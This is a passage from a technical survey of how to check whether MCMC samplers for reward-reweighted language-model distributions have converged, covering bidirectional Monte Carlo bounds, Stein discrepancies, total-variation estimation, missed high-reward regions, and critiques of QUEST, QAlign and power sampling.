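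The two estimates of Z can also agree when both are wrong. In the first section's example, where a rare group has 62 percent of the target's probability, both estimates are usually exactly 1, while the true value is 2.63. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* explains that the average over exact target draws tends to overestimate log Z, but the average over a chain that has missed an important region can underestimate it.

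### Changing the strength of the reweighting

A third check compares chains at neighbouring values of β. When 1/β increases slightly, the target's mean reward must rise at a rate equal to the variance of the reward:

change in mean reward ≈ (reward variance) × (change in 1/β)

The formula follows from differentiating the mean reward with respect to 1/β and uses neither Z nor q. In the three-text example at β = 1, the mean reward is 1.065 and the variance is 0.617. Raising 1/β from 1 to 1.1 should therefore increase the mean by about 0.062, and the exact increase is 0.061.

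The two settings must be far enough apart for the change in the mean to stand out from the noise. If the variance is 1 and each mean has an ESS of 400, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.07. A change of 0.2 in 1/β should raise the mean by 0.2, nearly three standard errors. With a change of 0.02, the check would have almost no power.

The same rule applies to any other summary, with the covariance between that summary and the reward in place of the variance. Suppose 40 percent of texts give the answer 12, and their average reward is 0.5 higher than that of the other texts. The covariance is 0.4·0.6·0.5 = 0.12, so the share of texts answering 12 should rise by 2.4 percentage points when 1/β rises by 0.2. If chains at both settings start from the same texts and never change their answers, the share will be the same at both settings.

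Chains that all stay in one basin pass this check, because the target restricted to that basin obeys the same rule. If half the chains stay in one basin and half in another, the combined set fails. Suppose the basins have mean rewards of 0 and 2, and the variance within each is 0.25. The pooled variance is then 1.25, but the mean reward rises at a rate of only 0.25 because the chains cannot switch basins.

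Chains at many settings also give a better estimate of Z, because log Z is the area under the curve of mean reward against 1/β, from 0 to the target's 1/β. With normal rewards and no maximum, the curve is a straight line and log Z at β = 0.25 is 8. Nine settings with 100 independent draws each estimate this area with a standard error of about 0.14. If the chains miss a basin at every setting from some point onwards, the curve is still smooth but too low, so log Z is underestimated.

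### Stein discrepancies

Stein's method compares samples with a target using functions whose average under the target is zero. If their average over the samples differs from zero by more than random error, the samples do not follow the target. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026) explains the version for continuous variables, which can use an unnormalised density. Text needs a discrete version based on ratios of probabilities.

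One such version, for texts of fixed length, uses a rule that turns every text y into another text y′ in such a way that each text is the result exactly once. For example, the rule could replace the tenth token with the next token in the vocabulary list, and the last token in the list with the first. If every text has positive probability, then for any function f,

average under π of [f(y′)·π(y′)/π(y) − f(y)] = 0

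The first part sums π(y′)·f(y′) over all texts, which gives the average of f, and the second part subtracts that average. Z cancels from the ratio, which is the same reason *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) gives for why its discrete Stein discrepancy can be computed.

In the earlier example of two texts with target probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, let the rule swap them, and let f be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The expression is −1 at the first text and 0.8/0.2 = 4 at the second, so its average under the target is 0.8·(−1) + 0.2·4 = 0. The faulty list that contains only accepted texts has equal numbers of each, so the expression's average over that list is 1.5 instead of 0. A Stein check on the program's output would detect this error, which tests of individual steps miss.

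A Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a set of functions f. Kernel versions use a set for which this maximum has an explicit formula. *Standardisation-function Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2021) lists versions for discrete data, directions, networks and several other kinds of data, most of which needed their own expression. *A kernel Stein test of goodness of fit for sequential models* (2022) extends the approach to sequential models.

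Long texts cause practical difficulties. Changing one token in a fluent text usually makes it far less probable, so the ratio is close to zero. But a text with one misplaced token may have a neighbour a million times more probable, and a few such texts can determine the whole average. Each changed text also needs a pass through the base model and a call to the reward model. *Kernelized Complete Conditional Stein Discrepancies* (Singhal, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports that kernel versions struggle in high dimensions. It instead builds the discrepancy from each variable's distribution given all the others, which makes the test more powerful than the alternatives tried in the paper. With a separate reward model, computing this distribution for one token requires scoring the text with every word in the vocabulary in that position.

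When deciding whether an average over a long run differs from zero, the user must also allow for correlation between draws. *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021) mentions this dependence in discussing the use of Stein tests to measure the bias of approximate MCMC.

*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) distinguishes between a discrepancy that detects convergence and one that controls it. A discrepancy detects convergence if it goes to zero whenever the samples approach the target. Conversely, it controls convergence if the samples must approach the target whenever it goes to zero. A small value can be treated as evidence of convergence only if the discrepancy controls convergence, and in practice separated basins weaken that control.

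To see why, suppose a basin holds half the target's probability, and the samples match the target perfectly within that basin but include nothing outside it. When the Stein expression is averaged, all terms cancel except those for texts at the border, where the rule leads into or out of the basin. If the border texts together have a probability of 10^−6 and f lies between −1 and 1, the average is at most 2·10^−6. This is far too small to distinguish from random error, even though the TV distance to the target is 0.5. Two proofs with different strategies are likely to lie in separate basins of this kind, because changing one into the other token by token leads through incoherent text.

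### Bounds from both sides

A lower estimate of log Z can be too low because the sampler missed an important group of texts. An upper estimate that must stay above log Z would reveal the error. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* explains why upper estimates are harder to obtain. A lower bound only requires finding some texts with a large weight, but an upper bound requires evidence that no other texts have a large weight. An exact draw from the target supplies the missing information.

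Bidirectional Monte Carlo runs a chain through a series of reweighting strengths in both directions. The forward run anneals, as in Dorman et al., by raising 1/β from zero to its final value in small stages. At each stage, it multiplies a running weight by exp(r(y) × the increase in 1/β), then takes a chain step at the new strength. The average weight over all possible runs is exactly Z, even if the chain mixes badly. The probability that the log of a single run's weight exceeds log Z by more than b is below e^(−b), which is about 5 percent for b = 3.

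The reverse run starts from an exact draw from the target and lowers 1/β in the same stages. Its weights average 1/Z, so by the same argument its estimate of log Z is rarely much too low. The average gap between the reverse and forward estimates of log Z is an upper bound on the symmetrised KL divergence (the sum of the two directions) between the forward run's final text and the target. Computing this bound requires neither q nor Z.

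In the rare-group example, the forward run almost always gives a log Z of 0. Suppose the run has 1,000 stages and proposes a completely new text at each one. If the exact draw belongs to the group, the reverse run stays there until the reweighting is weak, and its estimate is about 7 on average. The gap between the two estimates reveals the failure that the comparison between Z and 1/Z did not detect. However, 38 percent of exact draws lie outside the group and also give an estimate of 0, so the user needs several draws. With five, the chance that all lie outside the group is less than 1 percent. Each exact draw takes about 62,000 generations by rejection, so the work of finding the group is now done in obtaining the exact draws.

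The stages are essential because a chain that runs at full strength from the start gets its whole weight from the first text, and later steps do not change that weight. In the three-text example, the average forward estimate is then 0.50 and the average reverse estimate is 1.06, while the true value is 0.77. The gap of 0.56 is the symmetrised divergence between the base model and the target, and it stays the same even after a million steps. Stages shrink the gap. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, β is 0.5 and the chain mixes perfectly at every stage, the gap is 4 divided by the number of stages. One hundred stages give a gap of 0.04, which guarantees a TV of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.01 takes 10,000 stages.

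Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, apply the method to Bayesian models, where simulating a data set provides an exact draw without extra computation. As in Geweke's test, the parameters that generated the data are an exact draw from the distribution of parameters given that data. The resulting bound applies to the simulated data, so they add a protocol for checking whether it is relevant to a real data set. Text has one close equivalent, filling in a missing beginning. Zhao and colleagues generate 25 tokens from the base model and treat the last 10 as given. The first 15 are then an exact draw from the distribution of beginnings that lead to those 10 tokens. This way of getting an exact draw is not available for an ordinary reward and a fixed prompt.

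Zhao and colleagues also developed bounds for sequential Monte Carlo, which builds K texts in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, the algorithm copies promising partial texts and drops poor ones, using a learned "twist" function that predicts how much reward weight each beginning will lead to. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of Z, so its logarithm is on average a lower bound on log Z. The upper bound requires one of the K texts to be an exact draw from the target, which the algorithm must never drop. The gap between the two bounds is an upper bound on the symmetrised divergence between the target and the distribution of a single text that the algorithm returns.

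Using more texts tightens the bounds. Without copying or twists, the three-text example gives average bounds of 0.50 and 1.06 for K = 1, as before, and 0.60 and 0.94 for K = 2. On the strict toxicity task with a small story-writing model, sampling from the base model without copying generally produced no story that met the threshold, so the lower bound failed. When learned twists guided the copying, the bounds eventually converged as K increased. Using the twists to choose the tokens as well reduced the necessary K by orders of magnitude.

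Once log Z is known, the opening identity gives the divergence between the target and any sampler whose text probabilities can be computed. On the milder toxicity task, Zhao and colleagues measured a KL(q‖π) of 0.98 for a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and 1.11 for a sampler that used their twists to choose each token. The order reversed for KL(π‖q), which was 1.32 for PPO and 1.07 for the twisted sampler. KL(π‖q) is large when a sampler rarely writes texts that are common in the target, so these results suggest that the PPO model undersamples part of the target.

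These measurements do not transfer to a Metropolis–Hastings chain because its q is unknown. Its user has to anneal the chain and use the gap between forward and reverse runs. Alternatively, *AIDE* (2017) treats an algorithm's internal random choices as additional variables and estimates the symmetrised divergence between the outputs of two algorithms. In experiments on regression, hidden Markov and clustering models, this method detected failures that standard heuristics missed. It can measure the distance to the target only if one of the two algorithms is already known to sample the target accurately.

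### Total variation from next-token queries

KL divergence can exaggerate small differences. If one sampler keeps the 20 most likely tokens at each position and another keeps 30, the KL divergence from the second to the first is infinite, even though the TV between them may be small. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves how many queries it takes to estimate the TV between two models that generate text one token at a time.

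With access to the full next-token probabilities of both models, a user can compute the probability of any text under each. The TV between distributions μ and ν is

TV = average under μ of max(0, 1 − ν(y)/μ(y))

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so the number of texts needed depends only on the desired precision. Price and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to n/ε² is enough for texts of n tokens and an error of ε, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.1, n/ε² is 50,000.

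If each query returns only one sampled next token, their method needs about n²K/ε² queries, where K here is the largest number of possible next tokens. With K = 20, this is 500 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier method needed n³m/ε⁵, where m is the size of the whole vocabulary. They also cover next-token probabilities that fluctuate from one call to the next, as happens on real servers. The number of queries needed then lies between those for the other two cases, depending on the amount of noise.

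All these results assume that the user can give either model any beginning and ask for the next token. The reweighted target does not allow this. Its probability for a next token is proportional to the base probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over every way the base model could finish the text. Zhao and colleagues learn their twist functions because they can't compute these averages. The theorem for noisy probabilities doesn't cover averages estimated from sampled completions, because it requires unbiased estimates and dividing by an estimated total introduces bias. The chain's own distribution doesn't allow such requests either, because getting its next token after a given beginning would mean rerunning the chain until that beginning appeared.

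The TV formula is still useful for the chain's starting distribution. When μ is the base model and ν is the target, the ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, in which only Z has to be estimated. In the three-text example, only text A has a ratio below 1, and the formula gives 0.6·(1 − 1/2.154) = 0.32, the TV found in the first section. Another step never increases a chain's TV from its stationary distribution, as Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove for their samplers. The starting TV is therefore an upper bound on a correct chain's TV from the target at every later step, provided that the estimate of Z has not missed an important group of texts.

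Price and colleagues also used their method to compare software, measuring the TV between two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, running the same weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A text sampler may use one program to propose endings and another to score them, even though its acceptance rule assumes that both represent the same base model. If both programs support next-token queries, the user can estimate the TV between them before running the chain.

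## What can be wrong when every diagnostic looks clean?

Except for enumeration and exact draws, the checks described so far examine texts that some sampler has already produced. If an important group of texts is missing from all the samples, the checks cover only the rest of the target, which may look well sampled.

### A group of texts that no chain visits

Suppose the rare group of texts from the first section had a base probability of one in a million instead of one in 100,000. For these texts exp(r/β) is e^14, about 1.2 million, and for all others it is 1. Z is then 2.2, so the group holds 55 percent of the target's probability. Eight chains start from base-model draws, and each proposes 1,000 completely new texts. The chance that at least one of the 8,000 proposals belongs to the group is 0.8 percent.

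In the other 99.2 percent of cases, the chains accept every proposal and return 8,000 independent draws from the base model, whose TV distance from the target is 0.55. R-hat is still 1.00 for length, log-probability and any other summary that varies, and the ESS is about 8,000. No classifier can tell the chains apart, and coupled chains that share their proposals meet at the first step.

An independence sampler, whose proposals ignore the current text, converges at a rate determined by w*, the largest ratio of target probability to proposal probability over all texts. Here w* is e^14/2.2, or about 546,000. Wang (2020) proves in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* that on a discrete space, the TV distance from the worst start after n steps lies between two constant multiples of (1 − 1/w*)^n. The distance shrinks at the same rate from every other start,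 so a better starting text reduces the initial distance but does not speed up convergence.

The upper bound dates from the 1990s and follows from the same argument as the previous section's bound for suffix resampling, with 1/w* in place of a/N. Rejection sampling needs w* generations per exact draw on average, so the chain has no advantage over it here. For chains that start from base-model draws, the TV in this example after n steps is 0.546·(1 − 1/546,000)^n. It is 0.20 after 546,000 steps and reaches 0.01 after about 2.2 million.

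A chain inside the group moves only if the proposal also comes from the group, or if it accepts an ordinary text, which it does once in 1.2 million times. It therefore stays on a single text for 546,000 steps on average. In the rare run that finds the group, the diagnostics work as soon as one chain enters it, because that chain suddenly stops moving at a very high reward, which is visible in any plot of the rewards.

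Running more chains helps find the group but doesn't help sample it in the right proportion. Three million proposals have a 95 percent chance of finding it, however the user divides them among chains. But with 3,000 chains of 1,000 steps, only about 0.1 percent of the final texts will belong to the group, instead of 55 percent.

### What suffix resampling changes

Suppose all texts have the same length. Until a suffix-resampling chain finds the group, it accepts every proposal and moves around the base model's distribution. Such a chain spends one step in a million in the group on average, so the expected number of visits in 8,000 steps is 0.008, the same as with fresh draws. The chance of at least one visit is therefore at most 0.008, so suffix resampling doesn't find the group in fewer steps.

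It may need far more steps. If membership of the group depends on the first 20 of 1,000 tokens, only 2 percent of cuts can change it. The eight chains then have about a 0.02 percent chance of finding the group, and the number of steps needed rises from 546,000 to 27 million. Zhou and colleagues describe this kind of bottleneck in terms of conductance, a measure of how easily a chain leaves one region for another.

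Moving between two high-reward regions is harder still. Dorman and colleagues point out that an early cut discards nearly all of the text that earned the high reward. The new ending is usually ordinary, so the chain rejects it. They suggest drawing proposals from infilling models, which can rewrite the middle of a text while keeping both ends, but they did not test this.

Suffix resampling does much better when the reward gives partial credit. Suppose an opening has a base probability of one in 1,000 and multiplies a text's weight by e^7, about 1,100. Given that opening, an ending also has a probability of one in 1,000 and multiplies the weight by e^7 again. Fresh draws still need a million proposals on average to produce both. With suffix resampling, if the opening again depends on the first 20 of 1,000 tokens, the chain finds it after about 50,000 steps. The chain then keeps the opening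 for about 55,000 steps, because it rarely accepts a proposal that lowers the reward that much. If nearly every cut rewrites the ending, the right one appears within about 1,000 steps, so the search takes roughly 51,000 steps instead of a million.

### Why long texts make this common

Neither a base probability of one in a million nor a factor of e^14 is unusual for text. A 20-token phrase has about that base probability if each token has a probability of one half. For the power distribution with α = 4, the factor is p(y)^3, so each text in the group needs to be only 106 times as probable as an ordinary one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this is a difference of less than 0.005 in average log-probability per token. Halving β squares the reward factor, so a group with a base probability of 10^−12 could then hold more than half of the target.

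*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that Metropolis–Hastings chains for the power distribution mix slowly because there are so many possible texts. Karan and Du reported improved reasoning, which the paper attributes to the sampler's tendency to move toward high-probability texts rather than to convergence.

Many rewards also depend on a few tokens and give no partial credit. A checker that marks the final answer right or wrong gives the same score to a nearly correct solution and to nonsense. Dorman and colleagues consider Metropolis–Hastings ineffective for such binary scores, because the chain cannot shift its distribution gradually. They suggest a related score with many possible values. For unsafe text, the score could count listed words that suggest a text is unsafe. The chain then samples a different target, so its texts need reweighting,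 and it finds only unsafe texts that contain those words.

Gradients do not solve the problem, because they only describe how small changes to the current text affect the reward. If the reward is flat around every text the chain has visited, its gradient is zero there and does not point towards a distant group of texts.

Even when some chains reach a new group, the summaries may not show it, because two groups can have the same reward, length and log-probability. The group in the main example has an extreme reward, but the two answers in the section on R-hat have equal rewards.

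### Estimates a thousand times too low

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) provides a real case of clean diagnostics and wrong results. The study estimates how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice for the next token. The probabilities range from 10^−9 to 10^−5, and the models are small, with one, two or four layers. The reference values come from earlier work that ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

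The sampler works on activation vectors instead of texts. Each vector holds 512 numbers that the network computes from its input just before it scores the possible next tokens. Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to the vectors from ordinary inputs, and the sampler explores this distribution. The distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so extreme values are more common.

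The sampler starts with 2,000 vectors and scores each by how far the chosen token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival. It then raises a threshold in stages. At each stage, it discards the vectors below the threshold, copies the survivors and moves the copies for 900 steps with MALA, a Metropolis–Hastings method that uses gradients. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. For example, if a tenth of the vectors survive each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

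Some estimates were more than 1,000 times too low even though the diagnostics looked good. Noise in the reference values cannot explain errors this large, because their standard error is only about 48 percent even at a probability of 10^−9. The acceptance rates were close to 0.57, the theoretical optimum for MALA, but this is weak evidence of good mixing because the program adjusts its step size to reach that rate. The score's autocorrelation time was about 9 to 13 steps in the runs shown, far below the 900 steps per level. Five repeated runs for the same token also agreed closely, with a typical spread of at most about 25 percent.

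Parulekar and Liu blame the fitted distribution, which may give too little probability to the extreme vectors that produce rare tokens, and conclude that poor mixing within levels is probably not the main cause. To test this, they varied the thickness of the distribution's tails for 12 tokens on the most difficult type of input. The share of estimates that were 1,000 times too low was zero with the heaviest tails, 8 percent with the default setting, 50 percent with thinner tails and 92 percent with a normal distribution. The effect was much smaller on two other types of input.

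The trend is strong evidence that the fitted distribution matters, although each setting had only one run per token. But thinner tails may also make extreme vectors harder for the chain to reach, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations. Direct draws from the fitted distribution could separate them. If a token has a reference probability of 10^−6 and an estimate of 10^−9, ten million direct draws should produce it about ten times if the fitted distribution is accurate and the chain caused the error, but almost never if the fitted distribution is wrong.

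The acceptance rate, the autocorrelation and the agreement between runs are compatible with two explanations. Parulekar and Liu's is that the chain mixed well on the wrong target, like the biased samplers in the section on small models, so better mixing would not have helped. The other is that the score's autocorrelation fell quickly only because the vectors moved freely within the regions they had already reached.

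### Can any diagnostic settle the question?

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, prove that under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no fast diagnostic can work for all Markov chains. The diagnostic they consider takes as input a program that runs one step of the chain on n-bit strings, the starting string, a number of steps t, and a correct upper bound t_max on the mixing time. It must answer "yes" if the TV falls below ¼ − δ before step t, and "no" if the TV is still above ¼ + δ at step ct, where c is at least 1. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

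The diagnostic is allowed an amount of time that grows as any fixed power of t_max, so it can run the chain until the chain has converged. The task is still at least as hard as every problem in a class called SZK, which experts believe contains problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One of the hardest problems in SZK is to decide whether two programs produce similar or very different distributions. A user who can draw texts both from step t and from the converged chain still has to solve a problem of this kind.

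The proof requires t_max to exceed t by a large enough factor, about 22 if δ is 0.1 and c is 2. Judging convergence from the worst possible start, instead of a given one, is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. With no limit on the mixing time, the task is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe is harder still.

The theorem is about the hardest cases among all chains that a program can describe, and it does not show that text samplers are among them. A bound for a particular sampler may still be easy to compute, like the rejection sampling bound in the previous section. The theorem rules out a diagnostic that is both fast and always correct, but a fast diagnostic may still detect many failures.

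### Ways to lower the risk

*For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* recommends using more than one diagnostic, but warns that fear of an undiscovered mode can justify endless computation. The remedies below are more specific, and each addresses only some of the ways a chain can miss a region.

A chain started from a **planted text**, meaning a known high-reward text, can reveal a group of texts that the other chains have missed, but it can't show how much probability the group holds (see the section on R-hat). In the main example, a chain would stay at a single text with the group's reward and a base probability of 10^−12 just as long as at any text from the group, even though that single text has less than a millionth of the target's probability.

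To estimate a group's importance, the user can keep only the distinctive opening of the planted text and let the base model complete it many times. The probability of the opening, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the completions, is the part of Z that comes from texts with this opening. Suppose the opening has a probability of one in 100,000 and 10 of 100 completions belong to the group. This part of Z is then about 1.2, with a standard error of 30 percent. The other chains give a Z of 1, so they have missed about half of the target. The method works less well if the group is spread over many openings that each contribute little, and the user cannot plant a text from a group that nobody knows about.

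**Several values of β.** In the main example, the group's share of the target rises from 10 to 90 percent while 1/β increases by only 38 percent, so converged chains on either side of this range would give very different results. But a fresh draw has the same one-in-a-million chance of coming from the group at every β, so short runs will usually all miss it and show no jump. Dorman and colleagues checked that the distributions at neighbouring values of β overlapped, with a minimum overlap of 0.03. They calculated the overlap from the texts the chains had sampled, so chains that all miss the same group would pass this check.

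Karan and Du's block-by-block schedule gives each stage a good starting point, but it does not help the chain find an opening whose advantage appears only near the end of the text.

**Parallel tempering.** For text, the swaps described in the section on coupling take place between chains at different values of β. Chains i and j accept a proposed exchange of texts with probability

min{1, exp[(1/β_i − 1/β_j)·(r_j − r_i)]}

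where r_i and r_j are the rewards of their current texts. If 1/β is 2 for one chain and 1 for the other, and their rewards are 1 and 0.5, the probability is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Dorman and colleagues found that strongly reweighted chains often got stuck in repetitive text, and they propose tempering as a remedy, though they did not try it. An exchange can move a stuck text to a chain with weaker reweighting, which can leave it more easily. In the main example, however, even a chain with no reweighting finds the group only once in a million draws. Tempering helps when a chain has difficulty leaving a region, but much less when the difficulty is that the region is hard to find.

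**Independent search.** The user can search for high-reward texts without the chain, for instance with altered prompts or a model fine-tuned to maximise the reward, and plant any text that scores higher than all those the chains have produced. Parulekar and Liu note that finding one failure of a model is different from estimating its probability. An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence that no such text exists. In their comparison, two older methods that search over input tokens often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, and so estimated the probability of those outputs as zero.

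A successful search can also improve the proposals. Suppose half the proposals come from the base model and half from a second model that produces texts from the group 1 percent of the time, in the same relative proportions as the base model. The acceptance rule must use the probabilities of this mixture. For the independence sampler, w* then falls from 546,000 to 109. But w* depends on the worst case, so it rises again to about 100,000 if the second model assigns one of the group's texts only a thousandth of its proper probability. For a group that the second model never produces, w* is twice as large as without the mixture.

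When the reward has a known maximum, the user can also calculate how much of the target a run could have missed by drawing no texts from a particular group. The group must be defined in advance, for example as all texts above a certain reward. If none of 8,000 independent base-model draws falls in the group, its base probability is below 3/8,000 with 95 percent confidence. If exp(r/β) can be as high as e^14, the group could still add 450 to a Z of 1, so it could hold almost all of the target. If exp(r/β) cannot exceed 20, the group can add at most 0.0075, which is less than 1 percent of the target.

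A cap on the reward therefore makes a clean run more informative, but it also changes the target. Dorman and colleagues capped their readability score at 15, partly because higher scores are rarely used. They also found that the cap improved sampling, because a few texts with extreme scores had been causing very low acceptance rates.

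## Do published text samplers show that they converged?

Papers that introduce a text sampler usually argue that its chain converges eventually, and then measure how good its texts are. Neither step shows whether the chain was near its target when it stopped. The main texts of QUEST, QAlign, and Karan and Du's paper on power sampling report neither R-hat nor ESS, and don't check whether separate chains for the same prompt agree.

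### Rising reward and falling error

Faria and colleagues ran QUEST for 128 steps per source text, translating between English and German or Russian, and tried seven values of β from 0.01 to 1. The reward was an automatic estimate of translation quality. The average reward rose with the number of steps, while the average for independent samples stayed level however many they drew. The spread of the rewards also narrowed, which they take as a sign that the chain eventually reaches a better distribution. They say that mixing slows once the chain reaches high-quality text, because it then accepts only small changes, and they leave the number of steps needed for convergence to future work.

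A rising reward shows that the chain is leaving its starting distribution, but not that it is close to its target. QUEST's main target is exp(r/β) without the base model, and exact draws from it could be far worse than the texts the chain produced. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^135 texts of 30 tokens. Suppose 10^40 of these are good translations, the rest are nonsense, and the good ones score 4 points higher. At β = 0.1, a good translation has about 10^17 times the weight of a nonsensical text, but there are 10^95 nonsensical texts for each good one. The target is then almost entirely nonsense, so good output after 128 steps means the chain has not reached it. Among the seven values of β, good translations would dominate only at 0.01. The combined target avoids this problem because the base model gives nonsense a very low probability.

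QAlign uses the combined target. Faria and Smith drew up to 4,096 samples per problem on two sets of grade-school mathematics problems with β = 1, and 1,024 samples on five general benchmarks with β = 0.5. They chose both values to give an acceptance rate of about 50 percent, and write that this rate "ensures the chain mixes well". But a chain can accept every proposal and still rarely rewrite its opening (see the section on effective sample size). Faria and Smith also tuned β on 128 samples from one benchmark, GSM8K, and used the result for all the others, where the acceptance rate may differ.

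Their other evidence is accuracy. On the five general benchmarks, QAlign averaged 67.1 percent, compared with 62.3 percent for a plain majority vote over base-model samples. QAlign's error kept falling as the number of samples grew, while the plain vote soon levelled off. This improvement is useful, but it is not a sign of convergence. If the leading answer has a probability of 55 percent under the target, a vote among 1,024 independent texts already picks it 99.9 percent of the time. If accuracy still improves after thousands of samples, many votes may be nearly tied, but the texts may also be strongly correlated, or the chain may still be moving towards its target.

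The same experiments allow a better check, which is to compare QAlign with weighted majority voting. Weighted voting draws independent texts from the base model and weights each vote by exp(r/β). With enough samples, it must pick the same answer as a vote over a converged QAlign chain if both use the same β. With 1,024 samples on the 500 competition problems of MATH500, weighted voting scored 53.0 percent and QAlign 58.0 percent. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least 25 problems, so at least one had not reached their common limit.

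The scores do not show which one. Weighted voting fails when a few texts carry most of the weight, which the ESS formula for importance weights would reveal. A rough calculation suggests that the vote need not have failed. If rewards are normally distributed and every part of a text contributes equally to them, an acceptance rate of 50 percent corresponds to a reward standard deviation of about 1.5β. The 1,024 weighted texts would then be equivalent to about 120 independent draws from the target, enough to settle most votes that are not close. Rewards may vary more on competition problems than on the grade-school problems used for tuning, which would make the weighted vote less reliable.

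### Ten steps per block

The main dispute about convergence concerns the power distribution. Karan and Du build a response in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten proposals after adding each block. They sample new text at temperature 1/α, which is 0.25 for their usual α of 4. The target at each stage is the power distribution over texts of the length reached so far.

The early stages can favour the wrong beginnings, because they weight a beginning by its own probability and not by the probabilities of its completions. In the first section's example with the texts "ab", "ba" and "bb", using blocks of one token would give "a" a probability of 38 percent at the first stage, compared with 55 percent under the final target. Only a later cut at the very beginning can correct this.

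Such cuts are rare, as the section on effective sample size showed for responses of the maximum length. Karan and Du's responses on MATH500 averaged only 679 tokens, or about four blocks. In about nine out of ten runs of that length, the sampler never tries another first token.

Power sampling nonetheless improved accuracy. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 74.8 percent, compared with 69.0 percent for low-temperature sampling and 78.5 percent for a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems. It generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Its samples were more probable under the base model than ordinary samples, as intended, but their probabilities varied more than those of samples from the reinforcement learning version. Accuracy rose with the number of steps per block up to ten. Karan and Du write that it stayed roughly stable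 beyond that, but they do not plot those runs.

### A plateau in accuracy

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the number of steps more directly. Its method adjusts α for each question, samples up to 12 responses and takes a vote. The paper compared 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps per block on MATH500 and concluded that ten are enough in the settings tested. Going from 10 to 12 changed accuracy by −0.6, +0.1 and −0.5 percentage points on three models.

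This supports using ten steps to save compute, but results can level off when a chain is stuck as well as when it has converged. For a response of four blocks, two more steps per block add only eight proposals. If the relaxation time is 1,000 steps, eight more steps reduce the slowest part of the remaining error by less than 1 percent. Doubling the number of steps several times would be a much stricter test of convergence.

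Small changes in accuracy are also hard to measure. With 500 problems and three repeated runs, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 1.2 points, assuming that p(1−p) averages 0.1 over the problems, where p is the chance of solving a problem. The experiment could easily have missed a one-point gain. Changes on individual problems may cancel out too. If two more steps corrected 30 answers and spoiled 33 others, accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points.

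Xiao and colleagues also monitor the acceptance rate as a measure of sampler quality and stop adjusting α if the rate drops below 5 percent. This check detects chains that have almost stopped moving, but not chains that move freely while staying within one basin.

Their theory suggests a stronger test. They prove that if the sampler draws exactly from the power distribution, the share of correct answers changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log p(y). This is the covariance rule from the section on estimating the distance to the target. They ran Karan and Du's sampler on 20 questions at α values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to show that the best α varies between questions. These values are too far apart to apply the rule directly, but repeating the experiment with closer values could show whether accuracy changes at the predicted rate. A clear mismatch would mean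 that the sampler was not at its target.

### 400 steps and a hill climber

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* claims that the MCMC sampler succeeds by finding probable texts rather than by converging. It supports this with acceptance plots and traces of log-probability, but reports no R-hat or ESS for the MCMC chains. Its ESS figures are for Power-SMC, which resamples a population of partial texts.

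The acceptance plots split the Metropolis–Hastings ratio into A, the ratio of the two texts' target probabilities, and B, the ratio of the proposal probabilities. As α grows, A increasingly determines which proposals the chain accepts. The paper compares 400 steps of the chain with a greedy hill climber, obtained by setting B to 1. As α grows, the traces flatten at high log-probabilities, which the paper interprets as a failure to explore.

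How much B matters depends on the proposal, which the paper's formula doesn't specify. If the base model generates the new endings, log B has the opposite sign to log A and is 1/α times as large, so at α = 4 it cancels a quarter of log A. According to the paper, the log-probabilities of competing texts differ by tens, so the chain makes nearly the same decisions with or without B, and it is fair to compare it to a hill climber.

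Karan and Du, however, write new endings at temperature 1/α, so B can matter as much as A. Suppose that only the last token can change, that it has two options with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that α is 4. For a move from the first option to the second, A is 0.20 and B is 5.06, so the chain always accepts. With B set to 1, the chain would accept only a fifth of these moves and would give the first option a probability of 96 percent instead of the correct 84 percent. For longer endings, the probabilities of the chosen tokens still cancel, and the decision depends on how concentrated the model's distribution was at each position. Karan and Du's sampler is therefore poorly described as a hill climber that ignores B.

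Flat traces are also ambiguous. If the power distribution puts most of its probability on a few texts, a converged chain will stay on them and its trace will be flat. Running several chains from different starting texts would give better evidence, because if their traces flattened at different levels, some chains had not converged. The chain probably explores poorly in any case, since 400 uniform cuts of a 600-token text reach the first token less than once on average.

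The paper compares Power-SMC, but not the MCMC sampler, with simple selection. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6 percent, and a method that periodically keeps the most probable partial texts scored 70.0. This is good evidence that selection explains most of Power-SMC's gain. Applying the same conclusion to Karan and Du's chain depends on the plots and on the similarity between the two methods.

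### What the target itself favours

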